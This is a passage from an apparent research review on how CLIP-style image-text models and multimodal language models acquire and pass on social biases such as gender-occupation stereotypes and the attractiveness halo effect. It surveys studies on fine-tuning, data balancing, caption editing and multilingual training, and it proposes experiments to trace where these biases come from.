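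The title's claim about Indian surgeons is misleading. Indian faces made up 32.5% of the results for "surgeon", more than twice their share of a collection balanced across seven groups. But they also made up 36.8% of the results for general practitioners, 31.8% for ward attendants and 30.8% for ambulance drivers. In one model, they were the largest group for 28 of the 33 occupations. The models seem to return Indian faces disproportionately often for many prompts of this kind, rather than linking them to surgeons in particular. A search for "Photo of a person" would have helped to test this.

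The finding of strong age bias is also doubtful. Siddiqui and colleagues compared the results with an even split between three age groups, so a search for surgeons would count as unbiased only if a third of the people it returned were under 20. They warn that such biases could affect automated hiring, but they did not test any hiring system.

### Fine-tuning can overwrite a bias

Once developers train a model further, its original associations predict its output less reliably. Wang and Russakovsky studied this in image classifiers that learned without captions. They trained one model to tell men from women, so that its representations would contain a lot of information about gender. Three comparison models learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They then fine-tuned each model (continued its training on a small dataset for a new task) to recognise one of 11 other attributes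 in photographs of celebrities.

The measure of bias was the gap between men and women in the false positive rate, which is how often the model predicts an attribute that isn't there. After fine-tuning on 1,024 photographs, the model trained on gender had a larger gap than all the comparison models for four attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes. It was no more biased than them for the other seven.

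With enough fine-tuning data, the choice of starting model made little difference. For earrings, the model trained on gender and the comparison model had about the same gap after fine-tuning on 512 photographs. For bags under the eyes, this took about 4,096.

The mix of people in the new data also had a large effect. In one test, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women, and the false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, it fell to 5 points, and the model became slightly less accurate.

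These experiments may overstate how easily new data can change a system built on CLIP. Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer. They note that earlier researchers, who froze some layers, found that biases could persist even when the new data did not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky also studied attributes visible in a photograph, and expect stereotypes to transfer differently.

### Ten encoders with the same language model

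Developers of multimodal language models often keep the image encoder frozen. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether the encoder's bias affects such a system. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy (60 to 65%) but different levels of bias, and connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3. They trained only the connector, a small network that converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. All ten systems used the same training data and settings, so the encoder was the main difference between them.

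Before this training, they measured how much CLIP's accuracy in matching images with captions differed between groups, and which groups it favoured in searches for descriptions such as "a smart person". Afterwards, they measured how well the new systems answered questions and wrote captions about each group, and how strongly gender or skin tone influenced the answers and captions.

None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06), between bias by ethnicity in CLIP and bias by skin tone in the new systems. With no real connection, 28 tests would produce one or two *p*-values below 0.05 on average, so these results look much like chance.

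But ten models are too few to detect a moderate connection reliably. By a standard approximation, a true correlation of 0.5 would be significant only about 30% of the time. A correlation of 0.83, the average Ghate and colleagues found for direct use, would be significant more than 80% of the time. So the study is fairly good evidence that bias does not carry over to new systems as closely as it does to searches, but weak evidence that it doesn't carry over at all.

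The measures may also be too different to reveal a connection. A model that is less accurate at matching captions to images of women than to images of men doesn't necessarily associate women with nursing. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that mismatched measures may also have hidden the transfer of bias in earlier studies of language models, and finds transfer when it uses the same measure before and after prompting. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes earlier studies in which the connection was weak after fine-tuning but stronger with prompting alone. The results of Ramos and colleagues and those of Ghate and colleagues differ in a similar way.

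### Did the ten systems become the same?

Ramos and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to convergence among the connectors. The language model is frozen, so every connector has to learn to produce input that the model can use. If all ten connectors end up producing nearly the same representations, differences between the original encoders disappear, and the remaining differences in bias are random variation.

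To test this, they calculated how similar every pair of images in a collection was according to each model, then compared these lists of similarities between models. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before the training to 0.994 afterwards, with an increase for every pair of models.

This supports their explanation, but the similarity scores exaggerate how alike the systems are. Ramos and colleagues compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is high whenever all the entries are large and positive. Suppose one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.996, although the models rank the first two pairs in opposite order. The ordinary correlation between the lists is −0.5. The measure also covers everything in the images, and gender may account for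 only a small part of the score, so two systems could be very similar overall and still treat women differently.

Ramos and colleagues see their result as confirming Wang and Russakovsky's finding that models converge with enough new data. But Wang and Russakovsky trained the whole network on the new data. In the ten systems, the encoder still contains everything it learned from captions, and only the connector could have removed or ignored it. Training several connectors for the same encoder, each from a different random start, would show how much of the variation in bias is random.

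### No correlation doesn't mean no bias

Even complete convergence would not make pretraining bias irrelevant, as Ramos and colleagues conclude. Suppose three encoders have intrinsic gender biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the systems built on them label 30%, 31% and 30% of female doctors "nurse" but none of the male doctors. The correlation between intrinsic and downstream bias is zero, yet all three systems are clearly biased.

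The bias that these systems share could still come from image-text pairs. All ten encoders belong to a series trained on samples of LAION data, so they probably share many associations. If each of them associates nurses with women, the association could pass into every system without producing any correlation, because a comparison of the ten can only detect the effects of differences between them.

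The language model is another possible source, since it was the same in every system. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) compares the effects of reducing bias in different parts of a model. Changing only the image encoder eliminated the gender gap in CLIP. In PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model, changing only the text side reduced the gap to 0.01. The paper concludes that most of the bias is on the image side in CLIP and on the text side in PaliGemma 2. If most of the bias is also on the text side in systems built on Phi-3, that would help explain why the choice of encoder made so little difference.

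### One model, different biases

Describing a model's bias with a single number may also be a mistake. Ramos and colleagues grouped photographs of people that 29 CLIP models all represented as similar. The resulting groups showed sport, music, guitars, people walking and watermarked pictures. They then ranked the models by gender bias within each group and compared these rankings with the ranking for the whole collection.

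The rank correlation was 0.59 for the pictures with watermarks, but −0.01 for sport and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures of guitars. Results for skin tone were similarly inconsistent.

Some of this is probably noise, because a group could have as few as 100 images, and fewer of women or of people with darker skin. But we would also expect this if associations come from captions, because a collection of captions can connect men with guitars without connecting them with walking. An overall score would then poorly predict how a new system treats people in a particular kind of picture.

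### Attractive faces get better answers

Multimodal language models make biased judgements about people, whatever the source of the bias. *Beauty and the Bias* tests seven models with downloadable weights on photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothes. Each person appeared once in the original photograph and once with a beauty filter. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter. For each photograph, the models answered 91 questions by choosing between two options, such as whether the person was confident or insecure.

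On average, the filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions, according to the results table (the abstract gives 86.2%). Thirty-three questions contrasted a good trait with a bad one, which makes 231 cases across the seven models. The filter significantly changed the answers in 214 of these cases, and in all but four of those, the models gave the filtered faces the good trait more often. People show the same tendency, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect.

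These percentages are the share of questions on which the filter had a detectable effect, not how often an answer changed. The filter may change more than attractiveness. In some models, differences between races or age groups were smaller for filtered faces, perhaps because the filter makes age and race less obvious. Differences between men and women were larger for filtered faces in five of the seven models.

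The models also followed occupational stereotypes. They answered differently for men and women on 93.2% of the questions about jobs with a gender stereotype, such as "doctor or nurse". Every significant difference matched the stereotype. Race made a significant difference on only 35.7% of the questions about jobs with a racial stereotype.

Gulati's doctoral thesis, *Judging Books by Their Cover*, calls this kind of discrimination "algorithmic lookism". It also reports that Stable Diffusion tends to draw more attractive faces when the prompt contains a positive trait. Both the discrimination and this tendency are consistent with models learning the halo effect from captions that praise attractive people, but other text or later training could also explain it.

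### Preferences learned after pretraining

Reward models score generated images, and developers use the scores to improve image generators. Many of these models started as CLIP and then learned from people's choices between images, so researchers can compare their judgements with CLIP's. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the models trained on human choices favour attractive faces, while CLIP's scores depend most on attributes associated with women. The preference for attractive faces therefore seems to come from the later training, not from the image-text pairs.

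The comparison is good evidence that a downstream bias need not come from pretraining, even in a system built on CLIP. Later training can also affect how a system treats race. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that adjusting images to raise their scores from two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, made people of various races look increasingly White.

Tests of reward models can be misleading if they use edited photographs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) finds that changing a photograph's pixels in any direction can lower its score, so a darker version of a face may score worse just because it was edited. This penalty for editing can't explain the halo effect in Gulati's experiments, though, because the edited faces there received the better answers.

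### A few examples can reverse a bias

A model's judgements can change without further training. Users often include a few solved examples in a prompt to show a model what they want. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six multimodal language models up to eight examples that showed only men, only women or both.

In one task, the models chose "his" or "her" to complete a phrase about a person at work, such as "the doctor and his/her stethoscope". Without examples, MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples with women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. In a version of the task with two people in each picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after examples with men, but for 9.7% after examples with women.

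The effect was much smaller when the models wrote captions. Phi-3.5, for instance, gave the wrong gender for 2.25% of the women after examples with men, and for 0.79% after examples with women. The examples did not noticeably change the gender gap in answers to general questions about pictures.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples affect gender bias only when the answer contains gendered language. The models may be copying wording from the examples. After eight examples with "his", "his" is an easy guess for the ninth, whatever the model associates with doctors. The results therefore reveal little about what the models learned in pretraining, but they show that a short prompt can outweigh it.

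The bias can also enter through the choice of examples, which some systems automate by using CLIP to find those most similar to a new picture. When Xiang and colleagues did this with a collection with twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5's captions became at least as biased towards men as when all the examples showed men. The average CLIPScore, a measure of caption quality, hardly changed between any of these conditions, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the bias.

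## What happens when the training data are changed?

The direct way to test whether models learn cultural associations from their data is to train the same model on different image-text pairs, which few groups can afford. Google researchers ran several of the largest experiments on WebLI, the company's private collection of 10 billion images with alt text. Other groups briefly trained existing models further, changing only the captions.

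### Two kinds of balance

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of WebLI data. They distinguish representation bias, a difference in how often groups appear (such as more men than women overall), from association bias, a difference in what the groups appear with (such as more women among the nurses).

Balancing the number of women and men doesn't necessarily remove the association between gender and occupation. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of one person each. Women make up 80 of the 100 nurses and 370 of the 900 other people. Removing 100 men who aren't nurses would leave 450 women and 450 men, but 80% of the nurses would still be women. Removing 60 female nurses and 160 men who aren't nurses from the original collection would break the association too, leaving 20 nurses and 370 other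 people of each gender.

The balancing algorithm, M4, does something similar for many occupations at once. It gives each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping that pair. In this simple collection, the weights would have to meet two conditions as closely as possible:

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[q\,(s-0.5)\big] = 0, \qquad \operatorname{mean}\big[q\,(s-0.5)\,y\big] = 0$$

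Here *s* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *y* is 1 for a nurse and 0 for anyone else. The first condition makes the numbers of women and men equal, and the second does the same among the nurses. In WebLI, the algorithm could meet both conditions while keeping about 90% of the pairs.

The labels for gender and occupation came from an image classifier and from a search for certain words in the captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced every combination of gender and occupation labels, including women in the picture with "nurse" in the caption. A contrastive model should learn to associate women with nursing from that co-occurrence.

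### Less bias, but far from none

Most of the models had 30 or 100 million parameters per encoder and were trained on 1 billion English image-text pairs. To measure representation bias, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues checked whether the models matched 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people, more strongly with "man" or "woman". To measure association bias, they compared how strongly the models matched occupation names with photographs of men and with photographs of women.

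Balancing the data reduced both biases, while longer training on the original data increased association bias. The balanced models still distinguished men from women about as well as the other models, so they had not simply lost the ability to recognise gender. Because the model designs and the number of training examples stayed the same, these results are direct evidence that the models learn the biases from their training data.

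The size of the effect is clearest in two later SigLIP models, which were trained on 10 billion examples from a quality-filtered part of WebLI. Each model received a random photograph of a man and one of a woman, and chose which person had a given occupation. The score is the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table shows the largest difference for any occupation.

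| Test photographs | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender 69.4% of the time and the other 30.6%. After balancing, the split was still about 65 to 35. Balancing removed only 12 to 28% of the largest gap. Some of this reduction could be due to chance, since there was just one model for each version of the data.

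If the labels had been perfect and direct co-occurrence were the only cause, fully minimizing the loss would have left almost no gap. The remaining gap could come from people and occupations that the labels missed, or from related words and objects. Either way, it would still come from the data, but it would be harder to remove.

### Briefcases, cockpits and other proxies

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to remove such indirect links. They suggest that a model could associate pilots with men even when trained on balanced data, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They asked a language model for things that might link gender to occupations, and it listed 42, including briefcases, computers and sewing. They then made a second balanced dataset in which these proxies were also unrelated to gender.

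Balancing the proxies as well reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger embeddings and more training, but association bias was worse than when the data were balanced without them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the many extra conditions conflicted with the original ones, so the algorithm could no longer satisfy them all. They also point out that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen the dependence it is supposed to remove.

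The balanced data in the SigLIP comparison included the proxies, so balancing only gender and occupation might have reduced the gap more.

### How fast a model learns and unlearns bias

In some runs, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched from original to balanced data, or the reverse, after 10% or 90% of the training. Representation bias followed whichever data came last, even when they were used for only the final tenth of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of which version came first.

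Bias fell further as the amount of balanced data increased, which strengthens the case that models learn the bias from their training data. A single comparison between two datasets could reflect some accidental difference between them. A developer can fix a general preference for "man" with a little fine-tuning at the end of training, but using balanced data from the start works better for weakening the link between women and nursing.

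### What else the balancing changed

Balancing also removed people from the data, and an object detector found about 25% fewer adults afterwards. The models became better at classifying images and worse at matching images with captions, probably because few of the classification pictures show people, while over 40% of those in the matching test do. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues got the same pattern when they removed random pairs with people in them, regardless of gender or occupation.

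Having fewer people in the data might also weaken social associations, whatever the balance between the groups. The models still recognised gender as well as before, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues could have tested it with the random removal, but they used that only to explain the change in accuracy.

Accuracy doesn't always fall when the training data are changed. In the SigLIP comparison, the model trained on balanced data had slightly higher ImageNet accuracy (77.5% instead of 77.0%) and placed a correct caption among its top five for slightly more of the images (87.1% instead of 86.0%).

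### SigLIP 2 and the limits of a better recipe

Google later used the same balancing method for a widely available family of models. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report a large drop in representation bias. An original SigLIP model matched random images with "men" rather than "women" about 85.5% of the time, compared with about 57.3% for the SigLIP 2 model of the same size. A model with no preference would score 50%.

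Balancing the training data is the most likely reason that SigLIP 2 prefers the male label less often than SigLIP. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, nine SigLIP models of three sizes, trained on 1, 10 or 100 billion unbalanced pairs, all preferred the male label between 83% and 88% of the time. Neither a larger model nor more data made much difference. But SigLIP 2's training also included writing captions and predicting hidden parts of images, and a tenth of its pairs came from non-English web pages. Tschannen and colleagues did not train a version of SigLIP 2 without balancing, so the effect of each change is unknown.

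They also don't report association bias between gender and occupation, even though reducing it was one reason they used the method. Since the two biases responded so differently in the earlier experiments, the improvement in one is weak evidence about the other.

### Which pairs to throw away

Developers change their training data whenever they filter them, usually without thinking about social groups. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data* reports a controlled test in which the same model was trained on three sets of 5 billion pairs, one selected by CLIP, one by another quality filter and one sampled from the English pairs without a quality filter. CLIP's selection gave the best results on standard, mostly Western tests. Both filters worsened results on tests of cultural diversity and could also reduce fairness. The filter was the main difference between these models, unlike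 in Ghate and colleagues' comparison of released models.

Removing near-duplicates also has side effects. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one CLIP model on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download, and another on half of them. They selected that half with a standard method that sorts images into clusters and keeps only one from each group of similar pictures. Average performance hardly changed, but differences in accuracy between men and women increased. For skin tone and age, some differences grew and others shrank.

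The smaller dataset also meant half as much training, since every model went through its data 16 times. Slyman and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison by making another dataset of the same reduced size, but this time they kept the picture from each group of similar ones that best matched whichever kind of person was least represented so far. They defined these kinds of people with 110 descriptions that combined characteristics such as age, gender and skin tone. The algorithm kept a separate tally for each cluster, so that extra pictures of female nurses could not make up for a lack of female doctors.

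In nearly all cases, this model had smaller differences between groups than the model trained on data with standard deduplication. Changing which of several similar pictures were kept was therefore enough to change how the model treated people. One of the two main tests measured how often the model recognised people in 52 roles, so its results are more comparable to the errors with female doctors than to a link between a group and a pleasant word.

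Sarridis and colleagues (2026) add weaker evidence. Among 194 released models, they found seven sets of models in which the model type, image resolution and patch size were the same but the training data differed. Models trained on larger or curated datasets again tended to rely less on misleading cues, but their developers may also have changed how they were trained.

### Replacing "woman" with "person"

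Researchers can also edit captions instead of removing pairs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replaced words like "female" and "she" with neutral ones and found little effect on accuracy, but left the effect on bias for later work. Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, had already tested a similar change on LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP models, which were originally trained on between 180,000 and 129 million images.

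Each model trained for one more epoch, a single pass over a dataset. The share of captions made gender-neutral, such as "a woman walking her dog" changed to "a person walking their dog", rose from 15% at the start to 100% by the end. Control copies of the models trained for an extra epoch on the original captions.

Cabello and colleagues then hid the gendered words in captions and had LXMERT and ALBEF fill them in. The smaller LXMERT model chose a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%, and its gender score rose to almost perfect. But the scoring counted every neutral word as correct, so a model trained to write "person" would score higher even if it still associated women with the same jobs and objects. On another measure, the original LXMERT models had weakened the gender patterns in the data, while the new ones reproduced them almost exactly.

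The benefits of fine-tuning were uneven. For ALBEF and BLIP, accuracy on one set of questions about pictures became more similar for men, women and people of unstated gender. For LXMERT, a smaller model, the largest accuracy gap shrank by 4.5 points on those questions but grew by 0.4 points on another set. The control showed that most of LXMERT's general improvement came from the additional training itself, which may also have narrowed some of the gaps. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on whether the models' answers exaggerated gender patterns.

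When the researchers searched for images with neutral captions, every model returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women. Most of this excess probably came from the collection, which had 345 pictures labelled male and 207 labelled female (a ratio of 1.7), rather than from bias remaining in the models. Most results also come from single runs.

Neutral captions may help contrastive models even less, because a picture of a woman with the caption "a person working as a nurse" still links women with nursing.

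### Captions written by other models

Developers increasingly have AI models rewrite web captions to make them more detailed. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, tested how this affects gender bias. They paired the same MSCOCO photographs with four sets of captions, one written by people and three written with the help of language models. They then fine-tuned a copy of BLIP on each set and had each copy describe new pictures.

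Their main measure was how much more accurately a classifier could guess a person's gender from the captions than from human-written ones.

| Training captions | Average length (tokens) | Score of the training captions | Score of the model's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 11.3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

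The photographs were the same, so the captions must have caused most of the difference between the models. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with stereotypes, because long captions mention clothes and hair, which often reveal gender even when the description is accurate. The rate at which the models named the wrong gender varied much less, from 3.1% with human captions to 4.8% with FuseCap.

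Hirota and colleagues suspect that the language models add their own biases when they fill in details. For a photograph that a person described as a girl at a table with sandwiches and milk, the ShareGPT4V caption added a man on a couch and a guess about a family meal. A model trained on such captions may learn the captioning model's associations as well as those of web authors.

BLIP had already been pretrained on web captions, so this experiment shows only the effect of five further epochs of training on rewritten captions. No study, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have pretrained a model from scratch on rewritten or synthetic captions and then measured its social associations, even though rewriting captions has become common.

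### The names missing from CC12M

In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) replaced people's names in the CC12M captions to protect privacy, which changed about a quarter of the captions. Models trained on CC12M had less intrinsic bias than most others, and the name replacement looks like a ready-made experiment on captions.

Names often indicate gender or ethnic background, so removing them could weaken some associations in the text encoder. But Changpinyo and colleagues otherwise kept the captions as close to the originals as possible, so words like "woman" and "she" remained. Removing names, like using neutral captions, also leaves the link between pictures of women and the word "nurse" intact.

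The comparison also lacks a control. CC12M is far smaller than most of the other datasets, and its creators dropped captions without a noun or a determiner such as "the", as well as pairs in which no word in the caption matched an automatic tag for the image. Its predecessor, Google Conceptual Captions, wouldn't be a suitable control either, because it is a quarter of the size, has stricter filters and replaces names differently. It changed both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" to "actor", which adds an occupation to the captions of both men and women. CC12M's low bias is therefore consistent with an effect of names but provides almost no evidence for one.

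### English-only or worldwide pairs

Most developers of contrastive models use only pairs with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a model's knowledge of the world. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and those same pairs with the captions translated into English. Every model had the same design and processed 10 billion pairs, and they ran the training three times on each version. The table shows average accuracy.

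| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Recognising household items | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Identifying the country of a photograph | 23.2% | 37.1% | 36.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for an MSCOCO image | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as labelling the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower. It was also much worse at recognising household items in poor homes (29.9%) than in rich ones (62.4%). Training on translated image-text pairs from around the world shrank this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

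The last two versions contain the same images, so the difference between them comes from the language of the captions. Translation helped with landmarks, probably because the test used English names. Country identification depended on which pairs the model saw, and translating their captions made little difference. That test used only the image encoder and a readout fitted to 25 examples per country.

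These results are strong evidence that the selection of image-text pairs determines part of a model's cultural knowledge. They don't show the same for stereotypes, and Pouget and colleagues say they did not study how stereotypes relate to cultural knowledge. A model that learns to recognise more of the world's landmarks could also learn more prejudices.

The order of training affected landmark recognition, as it did representation bias but not association bias. Models trained half on English pairs and half on translated worldwide pairs named 48.3% of the landmarks correctly when the worldwide pairs came last, but 45.3% when the English pairs came last. Mixing the two throughout also gave 48.3%, with higher ImageNet accuracy than finishing on worldwide pairs (69.7% against 68.1%).

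## Which experiments would separate data transmission from the other explanations?

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues weakened CLIP's association between gender and occupation by training new models on data with whole image-text pairs removed. This changed both the pictures and the captions, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

The alternative explanations to data transmission are that the associations come from images alone, from the text that a language model learned from beforehand, from later training, or from artefacts of the test. Amplification is only partly an alternative, since the learning process can only exaggerate a pattern that is already in the data.

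The table lists six experiments and the result each explanation predicts if it alone is correct. The "gap" is how much closer a word like "nurse" is to photographs of women than to photographs of men. No one seems to have run any of the six in full on a social association, so all are proposals, though most borrow from published studies.

| Experiment | Data transmission | Images alone | Language model's text | Later training | Amplification | Test artefact |
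|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit captions, keep images | Gap shrinks as predicted | No change | No change | No change | Gap shrinks more than predicted | No change |
| Reassign captions between men and women | Gap disappears for matched photographs | No change | No change | No change | Gap disappears for matched photographs | No change |
| Plant an invented word | Gap follows the planted share | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap grows faster than predicted | Same gap at every share |
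| Train on the same images without captions | Association is missing | Association is equally strong | Not tested | Not tested | Strength varies with the training method | Association appears even without training |
| Combine several encoders and language models | Gap follows the encoder | Gap follows the encoder | Gap follows the language model | Gap changes between training stages | Gap is larger than the encoder's own | Same gap in every combination |
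| Use pairs from different cultures | Gap follows the caption writers | Gap follows the photographs | Same gap for every culture | Same gap for every culture | Differences between cultures grow | No relation to surveys |

Contrastive models trained from scratch have no separate language model and no safety training, so using them rules out two of the rival explanations. The "no change" entries for these two apply if researchers later connect the encoder to a language model and test the combined model's answers.

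### Edit the captions, keep the images

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and the captions call 8,000 of the women and 2,000 of the men nurses. Deleting "nurse" from a random 6,000 of those 8,000 women's captions would leave 2,000 women and 2,000 men labeled as nurses, without removing any pictures. If the captions cause models to associate nurses with women more than with men, a model trained on the edited collection should show a much smaller gap than one trained on the original.

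The edit also makes the word rarer, so the experiment needs a control. In a second edited version, researchers would delete the word from 4,800 captions of women and 1,200 of men. This leaves the word in the same number of captions, 4,000, but 80% of them still describe women. Any difference between models trained on the two versions must come from the link between the word and gender.

Rewriting whole captions would be a worse test than deleting one word. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on 100,000 pairs from each of two web collections. When they replaced the captions with more descriptive ones from a captioning model, the models performed as well as one trained on MSCOCO's careful human captions. A change in bias after such rewriting could therefore come from better recognition in general, a problem that deleting one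 word mostly avoids.

Researchers could also keep the captions and edit the people in the pictures. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) took 606,041 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions and used an image generator to repaint the people as men and as women. It then trained CLIP models from scratch, partly or entirely on the synthetic pictures, and measured their accuracy on ImageNet. An association test on such models would be informative because every caption with "nurse" appears equally often with a man and a woman. However, the image generator could add its own stereotypes, such as making the women look younger.

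### Reassign the captions

Shuffling captions changes which caption goes with which picture, but leaves the pictures and words the same. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) randomly reassigned 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the captions in a collection based on MSCOCO. They used the shuffled versions to calibrate a measure of how well images and text match.

The proposed experiment shuffles captions only among similar pictures, such as those of people in scrubs. A complete shuffle would be of little use for studying bias, because it would prevent the model from learning to associate the word "dog" with dogs as well as nurses with women.

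Suppose 80 women and 20 men wear scrubs, and the captions call 48 of the women and 6 of the men nurses. After a shuffle among these 100 pictures, each person has a 54% chance of being called a nurse, which gives about 43 women and 11 men. Gender no longer helps predict the word for someone in scrubs, so the predicted gap between a woman and a man in scrubs falls from 0.69 to 0. But women still make up 80% of the people called nurses (down from 89%), because most of the people in scrubs are women.

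The test therefore needs two sets of photographs, one of ordinary scenes and one in which a man and a woman wear the same clothes. If the gap appears only in the ordinary photographs, the association depends on clothes and settings. If the gap remains when the clothes match, it must come from other image-text pairs, from related words or from the test itself. Researchers should move captions between images only if the captions contain no names or gendered words. Otherwise, "male nurse" will end up beside a picture of a woman.

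For models that write captions, *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) measures, without retraining, how well a model predicts 50,000 training captions when given the right picture, another caption's picture or a row of zeros. At least 98.6% of the captions were harder to predict with the wrong picture. A similar check could show whether "nurse" becomes less likely when a man's picture replaces a woman's, but not where the model learned this. In some models, the zeros hurt prediction more than a wrong picture did, so the change can't be due only to missing visual information. This could also be a problem for studies that remove the image altogether.

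### Plant an invented word

Models already have many sources of information about nurses, so researchers could test for data transmission with an invented word, such as "tolvin", that appears nowhere else. They could add it to the captions of 4,000 randomly chosen images of women and 1,000 randomly chosen images of men, then train a contrastive model from scratch. If the model places "tolvin" closer to images of women than to images of men, it must have learned this from the planted pairs.

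In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) planted an artificial association in image classifiers, which learn from category labels instead of captions. They divided the categories of a standard image collection into two arbitrary classes, then inverted more of the images in one class than in the other. They varied the difference from none to complete and repeated each experiment with 20 random divisions. The classifiers didn't exaggerate the association when inverted images were equally common in both classes, but consistently did when the difference was intermediate.

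CLIP's similarities may not exaggerate the data in the same way, because Hall and colleagues counted the classifiers' final choices. A model that correctly estimates an 80% probability but always picks the likelier answer will give that answer 100% of the time. The exaggeration also occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Gender may well be easier to recognise than nursing, so the effect is worth testing for.

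Researchers could use a second invented word, "brenk", to test whether associations spread. They could add "tolvin" to the captions of some lantern pictures as well, and add "brenk" only to lantern pictures without people. If "brenk" also moved closer to women, the association would have spread through its connection with "tolvin".

An experiment with an invented word can show that training transmits associations of this kind, and how strongly, but not that CLIP learned its associations with nurses in the same way.

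### How the gap should grow

The strongest version of these experiments trains models with several different shares of women among the nurses. Suppose the collection has equal numbers of men and women, and a share *p* of the "nurse" images show women. The gap in PMI is then:

$$\ln\frac{p}{0.5} - \ln\frac{1-p}{0.5} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The cosine gap in the last column is this number multiplied by a temperature of 0.01.

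| Women's share of "nurse" images | Predicted gap | Odds in favour of the woman's photograph | Cosine gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 0.014 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.022 |

Researchers would divide each model's cosine gap by its temperature and plot the result against the predicted gap. If training follows the ideal solution, the points lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. Plotting against the share of women itself would be misleading, because the curve would bend upwards even without amplification. The prediction rises by 0.41 between 50% and 60% but by 0.81 between 80% and 90%. This may partly explain why CLIP's bias in LAION-400M rose faster than a straight line for the most strongly gendered words.

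A flat line would mean that the share of women in the "nurse" images makes no difference. If the line is flat but well above zero, the association comes from somewhere else. If it is flat at zero, the model may have seen too few nurses, so researchers should first check that it recognises them. A slope between 0 and 1 could reflect partial transmission, but it could also result from short training, or from scrubs and other clues that make gender less useful for identifying nurses.

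A line steeper than 1 would suggest amplification, but a mismatch between the captions and the test can also produce one, as Seshadri and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion. Suppose 80% of the nurses are women, and captions state the gender of 10% of the women and 60% of the men. Women then make up 90% of the nurses whose captions say only "nurse". A model tested with that word alone should have a gap of 2.20 instead of 1.39, even if it reproduces its data exactly. Researchers should therefore calculate *p* from captions worded like the test, or remove gendered words from all captions.

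A gap that remains at 50% comes from something other than the direct link between "nurse" and gender. It could come from related words, the clothes and settings in the pictures, or the test photographs. The invented word "tolvin" helps separate these explanations because it has no earlier associations. If "tolvin" also has a gap at 50%, the cause is probably the test or a general preference for one gender. If only "nurse" has a gap, related words and pictures are more likely causes.

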